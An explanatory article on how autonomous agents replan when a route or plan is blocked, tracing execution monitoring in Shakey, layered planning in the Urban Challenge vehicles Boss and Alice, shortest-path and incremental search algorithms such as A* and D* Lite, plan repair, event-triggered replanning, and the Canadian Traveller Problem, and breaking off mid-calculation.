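# How autonomous agents choose another course when a plan is blocked

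## What does it mean for a machine to decide during a task?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis, warehouse robots and programs that book travel are examples. Such an agent usually starts with a plan, a sequence of actions it chooses before it acts. A closed bridge, a flooded road or a broken tool can then block the plan. Engineers call it replanning when the agent responds by computing a new plan or repairing the old one.

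Here, a machine "decides" during a task when it selects among several possible actions by running a calculation at that moment, using information that arrived after the task began. This requires neither understanding nor a will. People still do much of the deciding beforehand, when they choose which actions the machine may consider and write its cost function, the formula it uses to score and compare the options.

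### A vehicle, four places and a bridge

Suppose a vehicle starts at S and must reach G. Two other places, A and B, lie on the way, and five two-way roads connect the four.

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| S–A | 4 |
| A–G (the bridge) | 4 |
| S–B | 5 |
| B–G | 7 |
| A–B | 4 |

Four routes reach G without passing any place twice. S–A–G takes 8 minutes, S–B–G takes 12, S–B–A–G takes 13 and S–A–B–G takes 15. If the cost function is travel time, the first plan is S–A–G.

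The table is the vehicle's world model, its stored account of what leads to what, and it can be wrong. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) based his account of robot action on the difference between the outside world and the robot's internal model of it. He argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings has to monitor whether its plan is succeeding.

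The plan S–A–G covers only one route, so if the vehicle takes a wrong turn and ends up at B, the plan contains no instruction for it. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet, including being at B. On this map, the best policy is to drive to A when at S, cross the bridge when at A, and drive straight to G when at B (7 minutes, against 8 by way of A). Boss, the car from Carnegie Mellon University and its partners that won a 2007 race for driverless vehicles, used a policy of this kind. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) explains that Boss's software computed the best path to the current goal from every waypoint on the map, so that if the car drove straight through an intersection where it should have turned, the next-best path was available at once.

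A policy still covers only the situations that the model contains. If the bridge shuts and the model does not include the closure, the policy keeps sending vehicles from A onto the bridge. Boss therefore recomputed its whole policy each time it observed a change in the road network, which was quick because the network was small.

### Reflexes

A reflex, such as braking for a child who runs into the road, ties a sensor reading directly to an action without comparing alternatives. Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, had several such reflexes. In *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, Raphael, Duda and colleagues (1971) describe seven "catwhiskers" around its body that made Shakey stop when one of them touched something. Higher-level programs could switch that reflex off for a particular movement, but they could not switch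 off another, which stopped the robot and backed it away by six inches when it pushed against an immovable object.

Reflexes like these protect the robot and whatever is in front of it, but they don't bring it closer to its goal. Another process has to work out where to go next.

### The loop, and how Shakey ran it

An agent decides during a task by repeating a cycle. It senses, updates its world model, checks whether the rest of its plan will still work, chooses what to do, and acts. Suppose the vehicle is halfway from S to A when it receives a message that the bridge has shut. The software marks A–G as impassable. The rest of the plan includes A–G, so the check fails and the vehicle needs another route. If the message had been about B–G, the check would have passed and the vehicle would have driven on.

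Shakey's builders gave an early and precise account of the checking step, called execution monitoring. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) say that a monitoring program must be able to establish at every step whether the part of the plan already executed had the expected results, which part must come next for the task to succeed, and whether that part can run in the world as it now is.

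To establish these things, the program needs a record of the facts each step depends on. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, supplied those facts. It built plans from actions with stated preconditions and effects, and it had to prove that each action's preconditions would hold when its turn came. The monitoring program, PLANEX, kept the facts used in those proofs. For any remaining stretch of the plan, it collected the facts that must already be true, leaving out those that the remaining steps would bring about. Fikes and his colleagues called such a set a kernel. For the vehicle at S, the kernel contains "the vehicle is at S", "S–A is passable" and "A–G is passable". It does not contain "the vehicle is at A", since the first step will make that true, and it contains nothing about B.

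PLANEX tested the kernels from the end of the plan backwards. If the goal already held, it stopped. Otherwise it ran the latest step whose kernel was true. It therefore skipped steps that had become unnecessary by chance and repeated steps that had failed. When no kernel held, it called STRIPS for a new plan. The test checks only whether the old plan can still work, so it does not detect when a better one has appeared. If roadworks ended and S–B–G dropped to 6 minutes, no kernel would change and the vehicle would go on towards the bridge.

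Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes a robot that must push three boxes together but whose model wrongly lists the door to the next room as open. The robot drives to the door, finds it closed and corrects the model. None of the plan's kernels, the sets of conditions under which its remaining steps would work, now holds. PLANEX, the program that monitors execution, then gives the planner STRIPS every kernel as a possible goal, because reaching any one of them would let the robot resume the old plan. The new plan takes the robot through two other doors to fetch the third box, and the last step of the original plan then completes the task.

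Fikes described this as an anticipated scenario, and Raphael and colleagues were also describing experiments yet to be run. The experimenters would put a box in front of a doorway that Shakey was about to use. A program would photograph the box, compute its size and position, name it and add it to the model, assuming, "perhaps optimistically", that Shakey could push it. PLANEX would then find other rooms and doors that fitted the same general plan. The team later ran and filmed these experiments, according to *Shakey the Robot*, a compilation of the project's reports. Looking back in Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), *Shakey*, Peter Hart, one of the builders, describes a "chasm" between planning for a physical robot and planning that only produces a printed list of steps.

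Shakey moved slowly through half a dozen tidy rooms, and not all of its successors took on the harder problem of perception. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) gave a planning system more developed replanning abilities, but he assumed that it would receive information about the world as logical statements. On a road, much of the difficulty lies in turning camera and laser readings into a statement such as "this street is blocked".

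### Three levels of a self-driving vehicle

Road traffic also moves too fast for one planner to reconsider everything at once. Engineers usually divide the work, and *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes the common division into three:

- **Route:** which roads lead from start to destination.
- **Manoeuvre:** whether to follow, change lane or yield, given the other traffic.
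- **Trajectory:** the exact path and speed over the next short stretch.

When a delivery van is parked on S–A, each level passes the failure upwards when it runs out of options. If there is room, the trajectory level steers round the van within the lane. If there is not, the manoeuvre level may change lanes. The route level has to give up S–A only when the whole street is full. Shakey already worked this way, and Kuipers and colleagues credit it as the first robot with a layered control architecture.

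In *Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues (2020) describe a newer design meant to detect the failure in advance. The manoeuvre level orders a lane change only if a simplified model of the car's motion shows that some safe trajectory can complete it. If a jam keeps the car out of the lane it needs for a turn, the car stays where it is and the navigation system supplies another route. They tested the system in simulation and on small car-like robots.

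### Alice

The way failures are passed up is easiest to follow in a vehicle whose builders wrote down every stage. In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the Urban Challenge, the race that Boss won. Driverless vehicles had to drive through an urban environment among other moving vehicles and obey California's traffic rules. The California Institute of Technology entered a large vehicle called Alice. Burdick, duToit and colleagues report in *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* that Alice drove about 300 autonomous miles in preparation.

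*Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge* (Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2008) describes a layered planning system for a driverless vehicle. A mission planner at the top chose the roads and issued one goal per road segment. Below it, a logic planner picked the kind of manoeuvre, and path and velocity planners computed the trajectory. Each order sent down specified conditions for starting and finishing, constraints, and a measure of performance. The layer that received the order reported back whether it was accepted, rejected, completed or failed, and gave the reason for any rejection or failure.

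When something blocked the lane, Alice began with passing and reversing forbidden and with a normal clearance from obstacles. If the path planner found no collision-free path, Alice stopped. If the obstacle was still there after a set time, the logic planner permitted passing. Next it might permit reversing, or back the vehicle up, depending on the number of lanes and how often it had already tried. It then reduced the required clearance, first to a setting called "aggressive" and then to one called "bare". When it had no options left, it reported failure to the mission planner, which changed the route, for instance by ordering a U-turn.

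Alice also had a reflex, a separate component that could override the accelerator if the vehicle was projected to hit an obstacle. Each time it did, the software reported a failure to the trajectory planner, which could then compute a new path. The mission planner also accounted for faults in the vehicle. If Alice could no longer shift into reverse, the planner avoided routes that needed a three-point turn.

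The qualifying runs tested all this on a course of about two miles. On the first attempt, concrete barriers stood less than a metre from each side of Alice in the starting lane, closer than its normal clearance allowed. The software tried and failed with one setting after another before it found one that let it drive, and Alice took about five minutes to get out. It also spent more than ten minutes trying to park beside another car, without success, and ran out of time. For about a quarter of the run it was in the "bare" setting, meant for open areas such as car parks. For the second attempt the team reduced the required clearance and loosened the tolerance for reaching waypoints, and Alice finished within 23 minutes with minor errors. Wongpiromsarn and Murray count even the first run as the intended behaviour, since Alice kept trying new strategies. That is fair, but the second run went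 better because people changed two settings, and the quality of Alice's choices depended on the thresholds that separated one option from the next.

They also point to a weakness that more persistence would not fix. If the sensors detect nonexistent obstacles that seem to fill the road, the logic planner tries all its settings and reports failure, and the mission planner turns Alice round on an open street. The logic planner's reply contained "failed" and a reason, but did not indicate how doubtful the evidence was. If it had, the mission planner could have told Alice to stop and wait for a better view.

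### Obstructions and closures

Once the route level accepts that a road is blocked, it needs some way of changing its mind later. Boss did not delete the road from its map. It added a penalty to the cost of driving there and let the penalty shrink with time:

c = p · 2^(−a/h)

Here p is the starting penalty, a is the time since Boss last observed the blockage and h is the time in which the penalty halves. If p is 64 minutes and h is 10 minutes, the bridge route from S counts as 8 + c minutes, where c is the current penalty, against 12 minutes by way of B. The bridge becomes the better choice again when c falls below 4, which takes four halvings, or 40 minutes. After that, a vehicle at S would go back to check the bridge. Urmson and colleagues note that Boss could waste time repeatedly visiting a road that never reopens, and suggest lengthening h after each visit.

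This is sensible treatment for an obstruction, which physically prevents passage, such as a fallen tree or a stalled lorry. A closure prohibits passage through a sign, a cone, an officer or a rule, even where a vehicle could physically get through. The two often occur together, but they need different evidence. Boss checked for obstacles stretching completely across the road, and it treated a blockage as gone once its obstacle map showed a wide enough corridor. That test would classify a bridge with an empty carriageway as open even if there were a "road closed" sign at the kerb.

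An agent should also handle a physical obstruction and a prohibition differently when it replans. Forty minutes may be long enough for someone to tow a lorry away, but a prohibition does not lapse just because time passes. The agent should treat a closure as a hard constraint, which it may not break even for a more efficient plan, until it has evidence that someone with the authority to lift the closure has done so.

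### Terms for vehicles on public roads

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. Its operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its developers designed it to work, which may differ from the conditions in which an authority permits it to drive. A route outside the domain doesn't count as an alternative. If B–G were a motorway outside the domain, every remaining route to G on the map would use the bridge, so closing the bridge would leave the vehicle with no way to reach G.

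When the ADS finds no alternative even at the route level, it should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. It may also request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the vehicle but does not drive it. That person might look through the cameras at A and confirm that the police have reopened the bridge. The ADS would still have to plan and carry out the crossing.

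## How does it find another route once it knows the road is blocked?

Once a vehicle's route level rules out a road, it has to search the map for the best remaining route. This problem is older than mobile robots. *On the History of the Shortest Path Problem* (Schrijver, 2012) describes work in the early 1950s on "alternate routing", which meant finding the second-shortest route when the shortest was blocked, for both motorway traffic and long-distance telephone calls. Human operators could use their judgment to choose another line when the direct one was busy, but the automatic exchanges that replaced them needed a rule for choosing.

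On the four-place map, software can list all four routes and pick the best one. This soon becomes impractical as maps grow. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote in 1958 that nobody could list every route for around 20 cities. Practical methods keep one number per place instead of one per route.

### Dijkstra's algorithm and A*

*A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* (Dijkstra, 1959) describes the standard method. The map becomes a graph, in which places are nodes and each road has a length. For every node, the algorithm stores the length of the shortest route to it found so far, beginning with 0 for the start and infinity for the rest. It then repeatedly takes the node with the lowest length not yet marked as final, marks that length as final, and checks whether going through the node gives a shorter route to any of its neighbours.

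From S, the algorithm gives A a distance of 4 and B a distance of 5. It settles A first, which puts G at 8. Reaching B through A would also give a distance of 8, so B stays at 5. The algorithm settles B next. Reaching G through B would give a distance of 12, so G stays at 8. The algorithm then settles G and stops.

A settled cost is final because any other route to that node would have to pass through an unsettled node that costs at least as much, and the remaining roads can't lower the total. This holds only if costs are never negative. Travel times never are, but battery use can be, since an electric car can recover energy going downhill. In that case the software needs a slower method, Bellman–Ford, which works as long as no round trip has a negative total. According to Schrijver, Dijkstra's own version takes time proportional to the square of the number of nodes, and later data structures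 made it much faster on maps with few roads per place. In 1958 an IBM 704 computer used a related method to find the shortest routes between all pairs of nodes in a 265-node network, which took about three hours.

Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out from the start in all directions, including away from the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, reduced the wasted work with an algorithm called A* (all three men also worked on Shakey). A* ranks each node n by

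f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. Their example of an estimate is the airline distance, which no road can beat. For travel times, the vehicle's software could divide that distance by the highest speed the vehicle may drive.

Suppose the estimates are 3 minutes for A and 6 for B. After examining the roads out of S, A* ranks A at 4 + 3 = 7 and B at 5 + 6 = 11. It examines the roads out of A next, which puts G at 8 + 0 = 8. G now ranks ahead of B, so A* stops without examining the roads out of B.

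That shortcut is safe only if the estimate is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved this by contradiction. Suppose A* is about to stop with a route that costs more than the best one. The best route then contains a node that A* has reached at the lowest possible cost but not yet examined. Its g is exact and its h is not too high, so its f is at most the cost of the best route. That is lower than the goal's f, so A* would have examined this node first.

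If an estimate is too high, A* can no longer guarantee the fastest route. If the estimate for A were 9 minutes, A would rank at 13 and B at 11. A* would take B, reach G in 12 minutes, and stop with S–B–G, although the bridge route takes 8. An estimate of 0 everywhere is always admissible, and it makes A* equivalent to Dijkstra's algorithm.

Closing a road can't make the best route any shorter, so an estimate that was admissible before the closure still is. Estimates may become too high when routes get shorter, for instance when a new road opens and the software took its estimates from the old network.

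### Reusing the last search

After finding a blockage, the agent could run A* again from where it stands. That is fine for a small network, and Boss did something similar at every change. A new search could take minutes on the large terrain maps that outdoor robots use, and the robot stood idle until it finished. Most of the search recomputes distances that have not changed.

Anthony Stentz's D* (for "dynamic A*"), from 1994, keeps the distances to the goal from the previous search and corrects those that a changed road affects. When a node's distance increases, D* marks the node as a "raise" state and passes the increase on to its neighbours, while "lower" states pass on reductions. Koenig and Likhachev (2002) write in _D* Lite_ that a later version of D* was ten to a hundred times faster than repeated A* searches, and that teams had used it on full-size outdoor vehicles. They also found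 its code hard to analyse and extend, with nested conditions up to three lines long.

Koenig and Likhachev developed their replacement in two stages. _Incremental A*_ (2002) presented Lifelong Planning A*, or LPA*, whose first search is the same as A*'s and whose later searches reuse the parts of the old search that still hold. LPA* measures distances from a fixed start, which does not suit a moving vehicle, because driving from S to A changes the vehicle's distance to everything else. D* Lite therefore runs LPA* backwards and stores distances to the goal, which stay correct wherever the vehicle goes, until a road changes.

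D* Lite keeps two values for each node. The first, g(n), is the distance from n to the goal as the last search left it. (In A*, g meant the distance from the start.) The second, rhs(n), is the distance that n ought to have, judging by its neighbours:

rhs(n) = the smallest value of c(n, m) + g(m) over all neighbours m

Here c(n, m) is the cost of the road from n to m, and rhs of the goal is always 0. When g and rhs agree, the node is consistent. A changed road can make them disagree at its ends, and D* Lite puts every inconsistent node into a queue. It orders the queue by a key with two parts:

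key(n) = [min(g(n), rhs(n)) + h(v, n) + k, min(g(n), rhs(n))]

The node with the smallest first part comes first, and the second part breaks ties. The term h(v, n) is an admissible estimate of the cost from the vehicle's position v to n, so the search favours nodes that could lie on the vehicle's route. The number k corrects for movement. Every estimate changes when the vehicle moves, and re-sorting the whole queue would be slow, so D* Lite adds the estimated distance between the old and new positions to k. This makes new keys comparable with old ones. If D* Lite later removes a node from the queue and finds that its key is too low, it puts the node back with an updated key.

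An update then runs as follows:

1. Recompute rhs for the nodes whose roads changed, and queue those that have become inconsistent.
2. Take the node with the smallest key.
3. If its g is higher than its rhs, set g to rhs and recompute rhs for its neighbours. If its g is lower than its rhs, set g to infinity and recompute rhs for the node itself and its neighbours.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the vehicle's own node is consistent and no node in the queue has a smaller key.

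Setting g to infinity clears the old distance so that nodes can't keep relying on it. S has a stored distance of 8 only because its route crosses the bridge by way of A. If the bridge shuts and A keeps using the 8 at S while S keeps using the old value at A, each node's distance can depend on the other's, with no open road to justify either.

### The bridge, step by step

The vehicle has driven from S to A, which took 4 minutes, and finds the bridge shut. Its stored distances to G are 8 for S, 4 for A, 7 for B and 0 for G. The software sets the travel time for A–G to infinity. All the estimates h are 0 here to keep the arithmetic short, so the key is just the smaller of g and rhs.

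| Step | A (g, rhs) | S (g, rhs) | B (g, rhs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge shuts | 4, 11 | 8, 8 | 7, 7 |
| Take A (key 4), clear its g | ∞, 11 | 8, 12 | 7, 7 |
| Take S (key 8), clear its g | ∞, 11 | ∞, 12 | 7, 7 |
| Take A (key 11), set its g to 11 | 11, 11 | ∞, 12 | 7, 7 |

The distance of 11 at A is the 4 minutes from A to B plus the 7 from B to G. After the last step, A is consistent and the only node left in the queue, S, has a key of 12, so the search stops. The vehicle drives A–B–G, and the whole trip takes 15 minutes instead of 8. B and G never entered the queue because their distances didn't depend on the bridge. The distance from S has changed from 8 to 12, but the vehicle doesn't need it, so D* Lite leaves that update unfinished.

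With an estimate that A and S were at least 3.5 minutes apart, the software would have given S a key of 11.5. It would have taken A first, with a key of 11, and ended the search without taking S.

No algorithm can recover the time lost by learning of the closure late. If the vehicle had known at S that the road was closed, it would have taken S–B–G and arrived after 12 minutes. Of the 7 extra minutes, 4 come from the closure and 3 from finding out about it only at A.

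Four nodes are too few to show much of a saving. Koenig and Likhachev proved that the search never processes a node whose stored distance was already right, and processes no node more than twice. They then simulated a robot that could see only the eight cells around it, on random grids of up to 40 by 40 cells, 10 to 40 per cent of which held obstacles. The robot assumed that unseen cells were free. How it should choose when that assumption is probably wrong is a separate problem. They report that repeated A* processed more than seven times as many nodes as D* Lite, and that the gap seemed to widen on larger grids. They counted operations instead of seconds so that the results would not depend on the computer.

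The saving depends on where the change is. A robot that sees only adjacent cells always discovers obstacles close to itself, where few stored distances depend on them. A closure near the goal can change the distance to it from almost everywhere. D* Lite may then process many nodes twice, while a fresh A* search with well-behaved estimates would process each at most once. *Fast Replanning*, a project page from Koenig's IDM Lab, lists the winning Urban Challenge entry and a Mars rover among the systems that used this family of methods. These methods matter less for a road network as small as Boss's than for finer maps with far more nodes.

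### Repairing the plan

D* Lite repairs its previous search to get a route as short as a fresh search would find, though the new route may have nothing in common with the old one. Plan repair instead tries to keep as much of the old plan as possible. Shakey did a simple version of this when it planned its way back to a point from which the old plan could resume.

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, showed that modifying a plan is, in general, as hard as making a new one in the worst case. They studied plans of the kind that Shakey's planner STRIPS built. For some restricted problems, modifying a plan is harder. A planner can find a new plan for these problems in polynomial time, but finding one that keeps as many of the old steps as possible is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. This remains true even if the starting state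 is the same and the new goal differs from the old one in a single fact. The added difficulty comes from having to find the working plan that keeps the most old steps, when a planner that starts afresh can accept any working plan.

The worst case doesn't rule out faster repair on ordinary problems, and Nebel and Koehler expected repair to be faster sometimes. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Plan stability*, using a repair method built on an existing planner, LPG. Their repaired plans stayed closer to the originals than plans made from scratch did, and repair could also be more efficient. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) explains that Fox and colleagues borrowed the term "stability", meaning the similarity of the new plan to the old, from control theory.

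Repairing a plan can be faster than making a new one, depending on the problem and the planner. A better reason to repair is that other people and machines may already have acted on the old plan. Suppose a delivery van at A has a parcel for G and then one for S. With the bridge open, it reaches G after 4 minutes and S after 12. If the bridge closes, a planner that starts afresh sends the van to S first, arriving after 4 minutes, and then through B to G, arriving after 16. A repair that keeps the original order reaches G after 11 minutes and S after 23. The new plan finishes 7 minutes sooner, but the van reaches S 8 minutes before the customer expects it, when they may not be home.

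The designer can settle this by including in the cost function a penalty for changing the plan. The van keeps its original order if the penalty for reversing it is equivalent to 10 minutes, but reverses it if the penalty is 5 minutes. This is close to Nebel and Koehler's view that keeping as many old steps as possible makes sense only where abandoning them carries a penalty. A penalty for switching also stops a vehicle from turning back and forth between two routes when the one with the shorter estimated time keeps changing.

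### When to replan

Even a fast search helps little if it starts too late. Suppose the bridge shuts one minute after the vehicle leaves S, and a message arrives at once. A vehicle that replans immediately can go back to S and take S–B–G, arriving 14 minutes after it set out. One that waits until it reaches A before replanning takes 15 minutes in total. One that replans every five minutes will be a minute past A, on the approach to the bridge, when it first replans, and takes 17 minutes in total.

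Replanning at fixed intervals is simple and limits how long the vehicle can follow a bad plan, but the timing doesn't depend on events. Replanning whenever the map changes, as Boss did, lets the vehicle react at once and also find better routes when they open up. But it takes more computation, much of it spent on changes that don't affect the route.

An agent replans least if it does so only when a change invalidates the rest of its plan. Shakey's monitoring program worked this way. *Hierarchical Topology-Aware Planning and Control of Underwater Vehicle-Manipulator Systems in Confined Environments* (Abdelwahab, Carli and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that applies the same rule to underwater robots with arms, which work in caves, pipes and cluttered structures on the seabed. At each map update, the planner checks the remaining part of the plan against the new map. If that part is still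 feasible, the robot carries on. If not, the robot holds its position while the planner repairs the route. This suits a robot in a narrow passage, where a needless change of course is risky. In 120 matched planning problems, the system completed more tasks than planners that searched all the positions of vehicle and arm together. This supports its planning method but doesn't show whether its replanning rule is better than another.

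An agent can also keep planning while it acts. *AURA* (Golestaneh, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses the time each action takes to improve the rest of the plan. While the robot carries out one action, the planner discards the branches of its search that the robot can no longer reach and extends the others. A second process predicts slightly wrong positions in which the robot might end up and computes a correction for each. When the action ends, the robot looks up the correction for the predicted position closest to its actual one. The paper reports up to 72 per cent less deviation from the planned path and up to 50 per cent less total task time than the methods used for comparison. AURA deals mainly with robots that drift from their plans, such as an arm that pushes an object and can see the result only after each push. A road closure is a different problem, and a search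 tree whose branches all use that road would be little help.

### Timing against frequency: CERT-Replan

A robot that uses any of these rules to trigger replanning might do better merely because it replans more often. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation*, ran a comparison that separates the effect of the trigger from the effect of replanning more often. Their system, CERT-Replan, steers a small robot among moving obstacles, so it plans manoeuvres and trajectories, not which roads to take.

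The robot predicts where each obstacle will be over the next few steps. A safety filter adjusts the next command if it would bring the robot too close to one. The trouble with relying on the filter alone is that it can go on correcting the same bad plan until no safe command remains. CERT-Replan therefore also scores the plan as a whole:

1. It compares recent predictions with where the obstacles actually went, and widens the safety margins when the errors grow.
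2. For each obstacle and each future step, it computes how badly the plan could break the margin, averaging over the worst cases only.
3. It scales these results, caps each at 1 and adds them up. If the total or any single score exceeds its budget, or the filter cannot find a safe command, the robot replans, provided that a minimum time has passed since the last replan.
4. It considers driving more slowly, stopping, shifting sideways, or passing behind the nearest dangerous obstacle. It takes the cheapest option within the budget, or the least risky one if none qualifies.

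In the main test, the robot crossed a corridor with 12 moving obstacles, and partway along, the prediction errors became larger and more erratic. Each method had 100 simulated runs of up to 60 seconds. The three replanning methods used the same planner, filter, options and obstacle movements, and differed only in what triggered a replan. "Periodic" replanned at a fixed rate, chosen to match CERT-Replan's average rate. "Slack" replanned only once the filter was failing to find a safe command.

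| Trigger | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Replans per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (filter only) | 79% | 12% | 9% | – |
| Slack | 83% | 9% | 8% | 14.2 |
| Periodic | 81% | 9% | 10% | 38.5 |
| CERT-Replan | 86% | 2% | 12% | 39.1 |

Periodic and CERT-Replan replanned almost equally often, but Periodic collided in 9 runs and CERT-Replan in 2. Periodic also replanned nearly three times as often as Slack and had just as many collisions. In this test, extra replans reduced collisions only when they came at the right moments.

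CERT-Replan improved safety more clearly than it increased the number of completed trips. It ran out of time more often than any other method, so some of the runs it saved from collision ended in a timeout. Suganda and Hu report that the differences are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.039). That must refer to collisions, because CERT-Replan had only three more successful runs out of 100 than Slack, which is too small a difference to reach that level.

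Switching plans at the right time also helps only if there is a better plan to switch to. In a second simulation, with 30 obstacles crowded together, CERT-Replan reached the goal in 97 per cent of runs, only slightly more than the filter alone at 96 per cent, because the alternatives were about as risky as the original plan. On a real robot with virtual obstacles, CERT-Replan succeeded in nine runs out of ten and the filter alone in six.

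Checking was much faster than replanning. On a robot's onboard computer with a powerful graphics card, the filter took 38.6 milliseconds on average, the risk check 38.8 and a full replan 262. The filter had to run ten times a second and the planner three times. Both met every deadline in 1,000 ordinary cycles and 100 cycles that included a replan.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. In theory, the total score is an upper limit on the probability of a serious breach of the margins. But when Suganda and Hu doubled the look-ahead from 6 steps to 12, the average score was between 35 and 39, which gives no information about a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. The score works as a warning signal, and its budget is a setting to tune. In a separate set of ten runs at the usual 6 steps, with a larger sample for estimating risk, the robot avoided collisions in only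 60 per cent, compared with 98 per cent in the main test. Suganda and Hu do not explain the difference. The simulated obstacles avoided one another but never reacted to the robot. Drivers and pedestrians do react, so when a robot changes its plan on a street, their reactions can make the predictions behind the new plan wrong.

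## How should it choose when it does not know what is blocked?

D* Lite and the other search methods treat a road as open until there is evidence that it is shut. A vehicle at S with no information about the bridge therefore heads for A, whether the bridge shuts once a year or every other day. To choose better, it has to take into account what it may find at A and what it could still do from there.

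### The Canadian Traveller Problem

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1991), in *Shortest paths without a map*, gave this problem its standard form, which they called the Canadian Traveller's Problem. A traveller has a complete road map, but snow may have blocked some roads, and the traveller learns whether a road is blocked only on reaching one end of it. In the usual version, blocked roads stay blocked and at least one open route always exists. A solution is a policy that gives the next move for every position and every set of blockages discovered so far.

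Papadimitriou and Yannakakis treated the problem as a game against an adversary who sets the weather to make the trip as long as possible compared with the shortest open route. They proved that deciding whether the traveller can guarantee a given ratio between the two lengths is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size and no limit on time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem.

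The problem is easier to solve when the number of blockages is limited. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (2024) reports that Bar-Noy and Schieber found that a polynomial-time method exists for any fixed limit k, although the problem is still PSPACE-complete if k can grow with the map.

Knowing the probability that each road is blocked doesn't make the problem easy either. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis proved that finding the policy with the shortest average travel distance is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their argument starts from a network in which each road fails with probability 1/2. Computing the probability that the start and the goal remain connected is already known to be #P-hard. They then add one extremely long road from start to goal that never fails. A good policy uses this road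 only when the rest of the network offers no way through, so the average distance is almost exactly the length of the road times the probability of disconnection. That probability can therefore be worked out from the average distance. *Complexity of Canadian traveler problem variants* later showed that this version is PSPACE-complete too.

A policy may have to distinguish whether each doubtful road is open, blocked or not yet seen. This is easy on a map with four places and one doubtful bridge, but with 20 doubtful roads there are about 3.5 billion combinations for each position of the vehicle.

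### Comparing with hindsight

A strategy's competitive ratio is the largest possible ratio of the distance the traveller covers to the distance they would have covered had they known all the blockages. Stephan Westphal showed that, with at most k blockages, the best ratio a deterministic strategy can guarantee is 2k + 1.

*The Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted and arbitrarily weighted outerplanar graphs* (Beaudou, Bergé and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple map that shows why no strategy can do better. The map has k + 1 identical routes that meet only at the start and the goal. Suppose each route takes an hour and any blockage is just before the goal. The traveller has no reason to prefer one route to another, and in the worst case the first k routes tried are all blocked. Each of those takes an hour out and an hour back, and the last route takes one more hour. The whole trip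 takes 2k + 1 hours, while someone who knew the blockages would have needed only one.

*Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* (2022) describes a strategy called BACKTRACK that achieves this ratio on every map. The traveller takes the shortest route that might be open, returns to the start on meeting a blockage, and tries the shortest remaining route. Let d be the length of the shortest open route. That route is always among the candidates, so the traveller never tries one longer than d. Each failed attempt adds at most 2d to the distance travelled, there are at most k failures, and the final trip adds at most d, so the total is at most (2k + 1)d.

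If the bridge on the four-place map is shut, going back to the start, as BACKTRACK does, takes 4 + 4 + 12 = 20 minutes, while replanning from A takes 15. But always following the shortest apparent route from the current position, as Boss and D* Lite do, has a much weaker guarantee. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) calls this strategy "greedy" and notes that its ratio can grow exponentially with k on general maps.

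They also show how it fails on an ordinary street grid. The goal is three blocks east of the start. After one block, the traveller finds the streets ahead and to the south blocked, so goes one block north. The street leading east from there is blocked too, and so is the next one. Each time, going one more block north looks shorter than turning back. With k blockages, the traveller covers 2k + 1 blocks to reach the goal, although a five-block route to the south was open throughout.

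The remedy is to limit how far the traveller goes in one direction before trying another. Suppose a walker knows that the goal is somewhere on a long straight road, but not in which direction. The walker goes 1 km one way, returns to the start, goes 2 km the other way, and keeps alternating directions and doubling the distance. In the worst case the goal is just beyond a turning point at distance d, and the walker covers 2(1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2d) + d, which is just under 9d. No deterministic strategy can guarantee a ratio below 9. Chernyshev and colleagues apply the same doubling to grids. Their traveller searches a square area around the start until it reaches the goal or establishes that the area contains no open route. If there is no open route, it returns to the start and doubles the size of the area. On grids without holes, where all blocks are equally long, the ratio grows only with the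 square root of k, and no deterministic strategy can make it grow more slowly. If blocks can have any length, the ratio again grows in proportion to k.

A traveller can also choose at random. With two identical routes and one blockage, tossing a coin leads to a one-hour trip half the time and a three-hour trip half the time. The average is two hours, whereas a fixed rule can guarantee only three. Demaine, Huang and colleagues, in *Canadians Should Travel Randomly*, give a randomised strategy with an average ratio of about 1.71k + 1 on any map with up to k blockages. Westphal showed that no randomised strategy can get below k + 1. Forecasts give limited help. For three or more blockages, *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* gives 2k − 1 as the best deterministic ratio when the forecast contains at most one error.

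These guarantees hold even if someone chooses the blockages to do the most harm. Blockages caused by snow or stalled lorries aren't chosen that way, and a vehicle with records of past blockages can use those records when choosing a route.

### Using probabilities

Let p be the probability that the bridge is shut. A vehicle that goes by A needs 8 minutes if the bridge is open and 15 if it is shut, so on average it needs

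8(1 − p) + 15p = 8 + 7p minutes.

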